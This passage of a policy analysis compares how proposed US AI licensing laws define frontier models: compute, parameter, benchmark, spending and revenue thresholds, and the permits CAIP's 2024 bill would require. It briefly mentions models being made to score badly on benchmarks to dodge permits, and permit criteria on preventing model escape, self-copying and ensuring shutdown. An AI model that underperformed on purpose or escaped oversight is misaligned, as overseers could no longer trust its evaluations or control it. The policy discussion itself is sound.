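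Joining the thresholds with "or" makes a definition hard to evade, because a developer who keeps the parameter count down may still exceed the benchmark threshold. The definition also covers any model that crosses even the easiest threshold. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training a model with one billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training a model with 80 billion parameters on the same text takes 80 times as much, about 4.8 × 10²³. The August draft treated both as frontier models.

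### The dispute over Llama 2

Critics checked the open-weight language models of the previous six months and found that nearly all of them exceeded the token threshold, including Falcon, MPT, Qwen, StarCoder and every size of Llama 2. Larsen had set the benchmark threshold just above Llama 2's score, but the token threshold covered the model anyway. He explained that the comparison with Llama 2 applied only to the benchmark, and that the token threshold was deliberately stricter because better methods would let developers get more ability out of the same amount of text.

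People worried most about the derivatives. A search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, returned 3,276 results. One critic read the bill as requiring a government review of each one and letting officials withdraw any of them at any time. People had already downloaded the most popular version more than 500,000 times.

The benchmark threshold of 70% would not have exempted them for long either. Llama 2 scored only 1.1 points below it, and dozens of fine-tuned versions already scored above it. A hobbyist could have crossed the threshold with a cheap round of extra training and found out only after running the test. Scores also depend on how the test is given. Careful prompting, with an adjustment for errors in MMLU itself, had just raised GPT-4's result to 89%. A statute that relies on a score needs to specify the prompts, the version of the test and who runs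 it.

The token threshold had a similar gap, which would have left CAIP to decide whether repeated text counts. One critic warned that the threshold would soon cover image generators and estimated that the popular Stable Diffusion was already within a factor of ten of it. Its developers had used about two billion pictures, with captions of slightly under 20 tokens each. That is about 40 billion tokens, one twenty-fifth of the threshold, unless each caption is counted again every time it is used in training.

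CAIP had also told readers that its proposals would not affect the vast majority of AI developers. After the criticism, it changed the sentence to say that the law would currently regulate only a few technical labs "and people working with their models." Larsen defended the original claim, noting that most AI development concerns small systems, such as image classifiers and weather forecasts. A critic replied that the people working with the labs' models numbered many thousands, and that about 2,000 of the 15,000 AI preprints posted that year on one server concerned language models. By that count Larsen was right about the majority, but the new wording still gave readers little idea that the people working with the labs' models included students and hobbyists.

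### Legal power and practical burden

Larsen's main answer was that the definition set which models the authority would have legal power over, and that a model meeting it could still be approved. Larsen agreed that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but argued that the threshold had to be set well below the level of danger because nobody can predict a model's exact abilities before training. Developers of plainly harmless models could use a fast-track exemption, and CAIP would exempt the open-source models already in circulation.

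The distinction is fair, since many regulators have authority over far more products than they ever block. But applying is a burden even if the agency always says yes, and one critic argued that the agency would suffer too. It would receive thousands of requests, nearly all unrelated to any catastrophe. It could either examine each one carefully and become so unpopular that Congress would abolish it, or approve them all without looking. This argument should trouble even people who share CAIP's fears, because reviewing hobbyists' models would leave officials less time to review OpenAI's.

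Larsen also wanted the government to keep the ability to stop the best open model from improving, not just to monitor development, because someone might build on that model to reach dangerous AI even if governments halted progress at the leading labs. A developer who planned to publish a better open-weight model than Llama 2 therefore faced a real possibility of refusal.

The argument about numbers reflected a disagreement about how close the danger was. Critics observed that 70% on MMLU was about the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and that GPT-3.5 was nowhere near able to cause a catastrophe. One defender of CAIP agreed about GPT-3.5's abilities but gave a 5% chance that a model with only 1,000 times its training compute would pose such a risk. In October, Larsen (2023) told the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, that training compute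 was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate a thousandfold increase takes just under five years, and at the tenfold rate that Kaplan reported in December it takes three. Anyone who finds the 5% estimate plausible has reason to want the agency in place early. The critic who worried about thousands of requests had never read a convincing story in which a language model of any size takes over, and so saw mainly drawbacks.

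### Repairs that pointed in opposite directions

Several critics proposed better definitions. One wanted to keep only the training-cost criterion, with a threshold of perhaps $10 million that would fall each year. Another suggested covering any organization with a budget of more than $100 million for AI computing, which would include all the big labs and exempt everyone else. A third wanted an agency to decide each year what percentage of the best model's performance should trigger the law.

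The cost threshold would fall over time, while a threshold set as a percentage of the best model's performance would rise as the best model improved. The word "sophisticated" in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had left open whether the standard would be fixed or moving, but CAIP's critics had to choose because they were proposing numbers. A compute threshold has to fall to mark a fixed level of danger. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, then after ten years 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what takes about 10²⁷ today, because ten doublings make a factor of 1,024. A rising threshold would let the law stop covering older kinds of system once people understand them.

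CAIP accepted part of the criticism. It dropped the token threshold, and Larsen promised a tiered system in which the lower tiers would require reporting but not a license. Larsen was less sure about sparse models, which have many parameters but use only some of them for each token. Critics wanted an exception for these models because a limit on total parameters exaggerates their power, but Larsen feared that an exception would add complexity and create loopholes.

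For a while after that, CAIP avoided numbers. In the October statement, Larsen asked that companies apply for a license before developing or deploying "a new frontier AI model," without defining the term. Officials would grant the license if the company's planned safety and security measures were adequate for the risks. That month another advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute (2023), published a governance framework that did include a number. It sorted systems into levels, and the lowest included any AI that only plays chess. The second level covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be useful to an attacker. Their developers would register with a national authority and submit to safety audits. The third level, for systems that could cause major harm, had a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

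### Four tiers

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its tiers in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Its *Release* (2024) lists the risk levels among the bill's key definitions. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the bill section by section and quotes the wording of the tiers.

| Tier | Description | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low concern | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks | Under 10²⁴ FLOP in the final training run | None |
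| 2, medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability | 10²⁴ FLOP or more, and no higher tier applies | Register the training plan; test every month |
| 3, high concern | Has such a capability, or is at or very near the frontier | Reaching 80% on any listed benchmark puts a medium-concern system here | Separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| 4, extremely high concern | Agency must write a definition within 12 months of passage | None yet | Agency must write deployment rules within 30 months |

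A developer would first estimate the compute for the final training run. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have no duties. Above it, the developer would have to register a plan before training that names the people responsible, the maximum compute, the purpose of the system and the place of training, including any cloud service. The developer would test the model on the benchmarks each month during training. If the model reached 80% on any benchmark, the developer would have to report this and stop, because the system would then count as high-concern and need permits.

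Benchmark scores are available only after training has begun, so CAIP used compute to determine which developers must start testing and the test results to determine which must stop training. Developers face uncertainty, since a company might spend millions of dollars on a run that it has to interrupt halfway, with no guarantee of a permit to continue.

The registration plan was also supposed to include the system's final benchmark scores, which thezvi found a strange request before training. CAIP presumably meant forecasts, which would be useful because a model that learns much faster than its developer expected deserves attention, but developers often can't predict such scores well.

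The 80% test could put a model in the wrong tier. An ordinary system could land in the third tier because its training text happened to contain the exam questions, while a developer who wanted to avoid the permits had a reason to make a model perform badly. CAIP made intentional sabotage of a score a misdemeanor. In thezvi's opinion, it should have been a felony, since it amounts to lying on an application.

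### Where the tiers were hard to apply

The high-concern tier included systems with a dangerous capability as well as systems "at or very near the frontier of AI development." CAIP thus combined the fixed standard with the moving one, which suits a group that feared both known and unknown dangers. But a developer can only tell how close it is to the frontier if it knows what its rivals have built, and companies keep their best systems secret for months. The tier would also never be empty, because each year's most advanced models would be at the frontier, and their developers would need permits even if researchers had shown that the models were safe.

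The bill may also have set a compute figure for high concern, but the passages that thezvi quoted contain none, and the only number in that review for the boundary between the second and third tiers is the 80% score. If CAIP set no such figure, the bill has no counterpart to the Future of Life Institute's line of 10²⁶, which marks where the institute expected potential for major harm. CAIP's 10²⁴, a hundredth of that, marks where light duties begin.

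thezvi, who otherwise agreed with most of the bill's core ideas, thought 10²⁴ was too low even as a boundary for light duties. The threshold did settle the old dispute, though narrowly. The largest Llama 2 fell about 16 percent short of it, so Meta would have had no duties for that model. The benchmark test applied only above the threshold, so a fine-tuned Llama 2 that scored 75% would not have created duties either.

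That depends on how one reads "final training run." The phrase seems intended to leave out the experiments a developer runs beforehand. But fine-tuning is also a training run, usually a very small one, and it is the last one for a derivative model. On a literal reading, someone who fine-tunes a model far above 10²⁴ has made a new system of low concern, because its final run is far below 10²⁴. A developer could use the same reading to split a large run in two. The agency could have fixed this with a rule that adds up all the training behind a model, but that would bring the hobbyists back under the law whenever they started from a large model.

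The bill also deemed any system below 10²⁴ FLOP to be of low concern, however dangerous its capabilities, unless the agency changed the test. Many of the specialized tools for designing proteins and genes that Titus had described to the senators in December 2023 would probably have qualified. CAIP described the low tier as systems without capabilities likely to pose major risks, but the test did not exclude small systems that had them.

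CAIP's bill barely defined the top tier and would have given the agency a year to do so. The agency would have had to consider whether a system's basic design is safe and whether mathematical proofs show that it will do what people intend. It would also have had to consider whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself without human help, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. thezvi expected the answers to be no for any system in this tier built with present methods, and so read the section as a temporary ban on such systems. On that reading, members of Congress voting for the bill would have approved a ban without knowing the threshold at which it applied. The agency could also have had a definition for up to 18 months without any deployment rules for the tier.

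### The yearly review and the short form

The bill required the head of the agency to review the high-concern thresholds by September 1 each year and fix any that were not adequate. The blogger thezvi noticed that this review would correct thresholds that missed something dangerous, but not those that also covered a great deal that wasn't. thezvi wanted the agency to ask also whether each threshold was still necessary.

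Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, and growing budgets are a reason to raise it, because more ordinary companies will cross a fixed line. In April 2025, in comments on a California report about advanced models, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete and need regular updates. It did not see this as a reason to avoid them, since governments also draw lines through things that vary by degree in other fields.

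Developers of narrow systems could train on a large scale without a full application by using a fast-track form of less than two pages. CAIP's examples of systems that should qualify included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for finding mineral deposits, search engines and image generators. The list also addressed the critic's fear that the 2023 draft would soon cover every hobbyist with an image model. Existing systems were exempt, as Larsen had promised.

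Such a list has a weakness, which is that it sorts systems by purpose. The blogger thezvi doubted that image generators belonged on it and argued that a system's underlying abilities should decide whether it gets the short form. Jules Robins, who read the bill at thezvi's request, gave an example of how a narrow purpose could hide a broad ability. The best way to predict supply and demand might be to forecast events all over the world, so a company could train a very general system and describe it as a tool for economic forecasting. This objection is stronger for large systems than for small ones, and CAIP could have answered much of it by excluding systems above some level of compute from the fast track.

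A month before the April announcement, the consultancy Gladstone AI had published a 284-page action plan on AI security, whose compute thresholds could also have been compared with CAIP's. Gladstone wrote the plan for the State Department after talks with more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated March 11, the bill corresponded to Line of Effort 4 of that plan, though CAIP did not necessarily agree with all of the plan's suggestions. CAIP did not claim that the bill and the plan used the same compute thresholds, so the correspondence is not evidence that Gladstone supported a threshold of 10²⁴.

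### A billion dollars

CAIP announced the next version of its bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on April 29, 2025. In its release, the Center for AI Policy (2025) described the scope as "targeted." The bill would apply only to the largest general-purpose AI systems, and it would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training or make narrow AI with limited applications. A covered developer would need independent auditors to confirm a system's safeguards, and then a permit to deploy it.

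This was much narrower in scope than the earlier drafts. Larsen had told the advisory committee in October 2023 that large training runs cost about $100 million and that some companies were planning $1 billion runs for 2024. The new threshold was therefore ten times the cost of a large run in 2023, and a hundred times the $10 million that a critic had suggested that August. Universities, startups with ordinary funding and people fine-tuning open models at home could be sure they were exempt without calculating anything. Narrow systems, which still needed a short form under the 2024 draft, now fell outside the bill.

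CAIP's stated reason was to let innovation flourish while keeping the most powerful systems under human control, and its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the group was not trying to stop AI progress. The complaints of 2023 probably also influenced the bill, since the new exemption helped the loudest critics most. Political caution may have played a part too, though CAIP did not present the bill as a compromise. On its web page about the 2025 bill, CAIP admitted that the text was ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025 and called it "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. The group was also willing to have congressional offices work on only a small part of the bill.

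The announcement is vague about what the $1 billion includes. It could be spending on a single run, on all of a company's training in a year, or on everything the company has ever trained, and each reading would exempt very different companies. Under the single-run reading, few developers or none would have been covered in the spring of 2025, while counting a full year's training would probably have covered the leading labs.

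A dollar threshold would also exempt more powerful systems every year. When the price of computing halves, a billion dollars buys twice as many operations, and more efficient algorithms get more out of each operation. Developers could eventually build, without a permit, systems that would have cost well over a billion dollars when the bill passed. One participant in the 2023 discussion had rejected a cost threshold for this reason and preferred effective compute, the measure CAIP itself had recommended to Blumenthal and Hawley. Bengio's warning to the senators about open-weight models also applies, since someone who built on a strong one would spend far less than the threshold.

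The rewritten bill still used compute in places, with a figure of 10²⁶ in parts of its definition of a frontier model. A critic objected that a statute should not contain a fixed number, because every model might one day pass 10²⁶, while an efficient and dangerous model might not reach it. The critic had overlooked a provision that CAIP pointed to in reply. It let the head of the new agency change the technical thresholds, including those for chips, hardware clusters and "high-compute" developers, and listed improvements in algorithmic efficiency as a reason to do so. This power is much stronger than the one Hawley and Blumenthal gave the Secretary of Energy later in 2025, whose new definitions would take effect only if Congress approved them. Legislators who accepted the narrow scope of CAIP's bill would therefore have had to trust the agency to keep it narrow.

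### From the model to the company

The $1 billion exemption changed what the law had to measure, because a spending threshold describes a company, while a compute threshold or benchmark describes a model. Two months after CAIP's release, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued for going further in this direction. It proposed that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies based on characteristics such as their total yearly spending on AI research or on compute, and should often deal with their procedures and activities. Rules about particular models and uses would still play a smaller role.

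Total research spending is harder to hide than spending on training, which is CAIP's measure, because a company can divide a training run or describe part of it as an experiment. But it has a milder version of the drawback in Warren and Graham's 2023 bill. A company's spending on AI research is a better guide to the danger of its models than its sales or number of users, but it still gives no information about any particular model.

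The Center for AI Policy did not take the idea any further. It later ran out of funding and stopped most of its work, so the 2025 text was probably its last attempt at a definition.

Members of Congress have since combined the two kinds of measure. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also sorts developers into tiers by size, according to a section-by-section summary from her office (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The large tier requires gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditures, and the very large tier requires revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in expenditures. Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below. Because a developer has to meet both conditions, a startup that spends billions of its investors' money on training but has no revenue yet would not be in the large tier.

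## Testing the definitions on real models

By the spring of 2024, drafters of a licensing bill had four definitions to choose from. Blumenthal and Hawley had named GPT-4 as an example. CAIP had proposed a list of thresholds in 2023 and tiers in 2024, and President Biden's executive order had set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The simplest way to compare these definitions is to apply them to the same models, as if each model had been built after the law took effect.

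### Four definitions, six models

For three older models the developers published both parameters and tokens, so the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives the training compute:

- GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020): 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023): 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, as worked out earlier
- Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024): 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For GPT-4, whose figures OpenAI keeps secret, the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from indirect evidence.

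Developers usually keep such figures secret from competitors, so few are public for the models of 2026. In December, however, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and follow instructions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, thought Anthropic's largest models might still have used more, and reasoned from a hypothetical 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0.

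Nesov earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Claude Opus 4 models too, but now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶. If a careful outsider's estimate can be wrong by a factor of three or more, the GPT-4 estimate could be too.

| Model | Training FLOP | MMLU score | "e.g., GPT-4" | CAIP's 2023 thresholds | CAIP's 2024 tiers | 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 44% | No | Covered, by parameters | Low concern | Not covered |
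| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 69% | Unclear | Covered, by tokens | Low concern | Not covered |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate) | 86% | Yes | Covered | High concern | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 87% | Yes | Covered | High concern | Not covered |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Not needed | Yes | Covered | High concern | Not covered |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10²⁶ (outsider's hypothetical) | Not needed | Yes | Covered | High concern | Covered, if the figure is right |

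CAIP's 2023 draft gives the oddest results. It covered GPT-3, a 2020 model that answers fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly, because GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. It covered Llama 2 70B, a much better model from 2023, only because of the token threshold. When CAIP dropped that threshold, GPT-3 stayed covered, but Llama 2 70B fell just below both the parameter and benchmark thresholds and would have been exempt unless the draft's cost threshold covered it.

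The 2024 tiers put the models in a sensible order, but models soon reached the upper tier. Three months after CAIP published the tiers, Meta released Llama 3.1 in several sizes. The middle one has 70 billion parameters and took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scores above 80% on MMLU, so it would have needed the same permits as the largest version if MMLU was among the listed benchmarks. Meta made the trained parameters of both publicly available.

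By design, the 10²⁶ threshold covered no model that existed when Biden signed the order. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass it, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. But in 2026 most new Claude models fall below the threshold, as GPT-3 does. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face had fallen outside regulation because the rules relied on this threshold alone, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

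### How a fixed threshold ages

As budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold every year. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and objects that lawmakers meant to cover only a handful.

Better algorithms work the other way, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. Then they fitted a simple equation:

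ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in ability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same ability a year later with the compute divided by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

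The result fits other evidence. The best models gain about 0.55 points a year on this scale, and better algorithms account for about 0.3 of that. If compute accounts for the other 0.25, it grew by a factor of e^(0.25/0.168), or about 4.4, each year. This is close to the factor of 4.2 that Larsen gave the National AI Advisory Committee in 2023.

Suppose that Congress sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because a model needs that much compute, on the day the law passes, to gain some ability that worries legislators. Suppose also that a mid-sized developer is then training with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and increases its compute 4.2-fold a year for two years, as fast as the rest of the industry.

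| | At passage | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the worrying ability | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute the mid-sized developer uses | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

After two years, anyone can reach the worrying ability with one thirty-sixth of the original compute. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $62 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $160 million, and a run with one thirty-sixth of the compute, 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would cost under $5 million.

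The mid-sized developer reaches the worrying ability after about ten and a half months but needs no license for another 13 months, when it crosses the legal threshold. The law therefore covers this developer over a year late by a fixed standard of danger, but by a moving standard it should never cover the developer, which is still as far behind the leaders as it was at the start. The growing number of models above 10²⁶ is a fault in the law only by the moving standard, which Maldonado prefers.

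The sixfold figure is uncertain. Meta's Llama 2 models give a 4-fold gain a year, its Llama 3.1 models give 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Over two years, the 4-fold rate would cut the compute needed for the worrying ability to about 6 × 10²⁴, and the 20-fold rate would cut it to 2.5 × 10²³, less than GPT-3 used. Ho and colleagues distrusted the 20-fold estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also had to assume that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs.

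Comparing two models gives a slower rate. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 scores slightly higher on MMLU. The compute needed therefore fell roughly threefold a year, though both models score near 90% on the exam, which leaves little room for the newer one to show improvement. Parameter and compute thresholds would also have classified V3 differently. Its total parameter count is more than eight times CAIP's 2023 threshold, but its training compute is well under a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

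Neither estimate includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation. New York's RAISE Act at first covered them, but the legislature replaced that provision with California's wording in March 2026, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

Specialists have not given up on compute despite these problems. The Institute for Law & AI considers compute thresholds imperfect but among the best available ways to pick out models for further scrutiny. The center-left think tank Third Way argues in *What Are Frontier AI Models* that the design of the policy matters more than finding the technically correct definition. That is easier to accept for a reporting law, where a threshold set ten times too low wastes a few hours of form-filling, than for a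 licensing law, where it may stop a harmless project.

### Letting an agency move the threshold

The most common remedy is to write a number into the law and let an agency change it. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission may amend that figure. Maldonado points out that California's SB 53, by contrast, only requires officials to reassess its threshold of 10²⁶ every year.

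The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text dated July 22, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold of 10²⁶ but not lower it. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but an official who concluded that 10²⁵ was right would have to leave it at 10²⁶.

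CAIP's 2024 draft, with its one-sided yearly review, leaned the other way. Both drafts guard against the mistake their supporters fear most, and their definitions would become even less accurate over time.

Even an agency that could raise or lower the threshold would be slow to do so. The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years, and a new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it falls about 88-fold in two and a half years. A yearly review would reduce the error, but companies plan large training runs many months ahead and would be less certain whether they will need a license.

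Anthropic would set the threshold lower. It called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, IT之家 reported. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used for leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison with 10²⁷, since most of Anthropic's new models use less than a tenth of that. Sacks's worry about cost is better founded, because a run of 10²⁵ costs about $16 million in rented chips at the prices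 above, which a well-funded startup can afford. But that startup would be exempt if the lower threshold applied only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes.

### Counting effective compute

To calculate effective compute, the measure CAIP recommended to Blumenthal and Hawley, an agency could pick a reference year and multiply:

effective compute = actual compute × (yearly gain)^(years since the reference year)

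A threshold of 10²⁶ in effective compute would never need updating for better algorithms, but a company would have to know the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to apply it. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations two years after the reference year, a fourfold yearly gain gives an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁵, so the model needs no license. A sixfold gain gives 1.8 × 10²⁶, so it needs one. Both rates are well within the range that Ho and colleagues report, so whoever sets the official rate in effect decides who is covered.

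A single rate for the whole industry would also be unfair, because developers do not improve at the same speed. It would understate the progress of a company as efficient as Anthropic believes itself to be, and overstate that of a company still using old methods. New designs make the differences larger. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, cites Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. The agency could measure each company's efficiency separately, but it would need the companies' most closely guarded research.

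By Nesov's guess, the adjustment could matter soon. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and improvements made in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, a developer using them could match it with about 10²⁶ operations. With slightly more improvement, an equally capable model would fall below the legal threshold.

An agency could avoid the conversion by measuring the model directly. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure automatically accounts for improvements in algorithms. Pachocki proposed it for voluntary limits, but a statute could also use it as a trigger.

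Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his figures. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower, 137 against 149. A license based on loss would have covered GPT-4.5 before o3, and Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. The same data counts against CAIP's 2024 wording if "final training run" means only pretraining. The FRONTIER Act avoids that gap by adding any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer to the original run.

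### Measuring against the best model

In 2023, one of CAIP's critics proposed a relative threshold, which would cover every model within some distance of the best one. It would not need adjusting for better algorithms or larger budgets, since both raise the best model's score along with the scores of other models.

On the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 led in late 2025 with a score of 2.65. A law covering every model within 0.3 points of the best would then have had a threshold of 2.35. It would have covered OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and xAI's Grok 4, but not Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 2.26. Anthropic had released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. A license meant to prevent that danger would not have applied to Opus 4.

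Models would also leave the covered group quickly. The best score rises by 0.55 a year, so a model that leads on its release day falls 0.3 behind after about six and a half months, however capable it is. A developer's status would depend on its rivals' releases, which it cannot foresee when it starts training, and on which tests count. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so a different mix of tests could change whether the law covers a company.

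The EU has combined a relative test with a fixed one. A developer must come forward if its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The model falls under the stricter rules by default, but the developer, which knows it best, can escape them by demonstrating that it is less capable than the most advanced models. Like any relative test, this can exempt a model that is still dangerous once more advanced ones appear. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, develop and regularly revise a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question. Such a definition could keep an old danger covered, but only if the center's tests can detect it.

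### Spending and revenue tests

Revenue is easier to measure than a model's abilities, and several laws now use it to set how strict a developer's duties are. California reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The draft federal Great American AI Act adds a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

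The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed scheme. Its financial tests apply to a developer and its affiliates together, over the preceding 36 months, and a company's tier is reassessed on the first day of each month.

| Tier | Test in the July 2026 text | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
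| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for a yearly independent audit, and register |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

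The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out these duties. The scheme licenses only the verification organizations, which must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The news site Transformer reported in December 2026 that Trahan had since revised the bill.

The definitions close some obvious loopholes. Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding a higher tier by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, and the three-year window makes it hard to do so by delaying a purchase. Spending includes development, fine-tuning, security and evaluation as well as training, which leaves little room to relabel costs. A minor drawback is that money spent on safety testing also counts and could move a careful developer into a higher tier.

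The larger weakness is that the financial tests add to the compute threshold instead of replacing it. A company that spent $10 billion but kept every model under 10²⁶ would have no duties. One model above the threshold would make it a frontier developer, but its risk plan and its reports on new models would have to cover only the models above it. By Kaplan's figures, that would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. A spending test could fill this gap if it stood alone and applied to all of a large developer's models, but the bill would then also cover harmless ones.

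CAIP's 2025 draft relied more heavily on spending. If its $1 billion exemption refers to a single training run, it corresponds to about 6 × 10²⁶ operations at $2 per chip-hour, six times the threshold in Biden's order. On that reading, every model in the comparison above would have been exempt. Even Claude Fable 5.0, at Nesov's hypothetical figure, would have cost only about $490 million to train.

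## Designing the license: agency, conditions and legal limits

Besides defining who must apply for a license, the drafter has to decide what an applicant must show, who judges the application, and what happens to a company that goes ahead without permission. Among the proposals that began in 2023, only CAIP's bill of April 2024 set out the whole process in detail.

### One developer's path through the 2024 bill

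Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is above CAIP's first threshold, so the model starts in the medium-concern tier. The company registers its plan and begins training. If it uses its chips as efficiently as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, the run will take about 4 million chip-hours, or six weeks, and cost about $8 million at $2 per chip-hour. After a month, the company runs the required tests and the model scores 81% on one of the listed benchmarks. The company must report this and stop training, because it now has a high-concern system and needs four permits.

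The blogger thezvi lists what each permit would cover and the rubrics, or scoring criteria, for each.

| Permit | Covers | What officials would score | Needs a new permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One collection of hardware | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft | Substantial additions or changes |
| Training | One system | Intended limits on its abilities and why they are safe; a theory of how abilities will develop; plans for surprises; compute budget and schedule; safeguards against the model's escape | Features missing from the first application |
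| Model weights | Possession of one set of trained parameters | Knowledge of who the customers are, protection against theft, limits on access, danger of the weights | Any other set |
| Deployment | A final version, for a specific set of users | Evidence that the system is reliably aligned; tracing, monitoring and shutdown; control over later modifications and over use in countries without adequate safety laws; ability to copy itself or advance AI; catastrophic risks such as bioweapons | A substantial change to the model or its users |

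The company already has a half-trained model whose weights now require a permit, so it would need a grace period while it applied. It must also explain what it expects the model to be able to do, just after the model has improved faster than planned. The bill would score applicants partly on their "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities".

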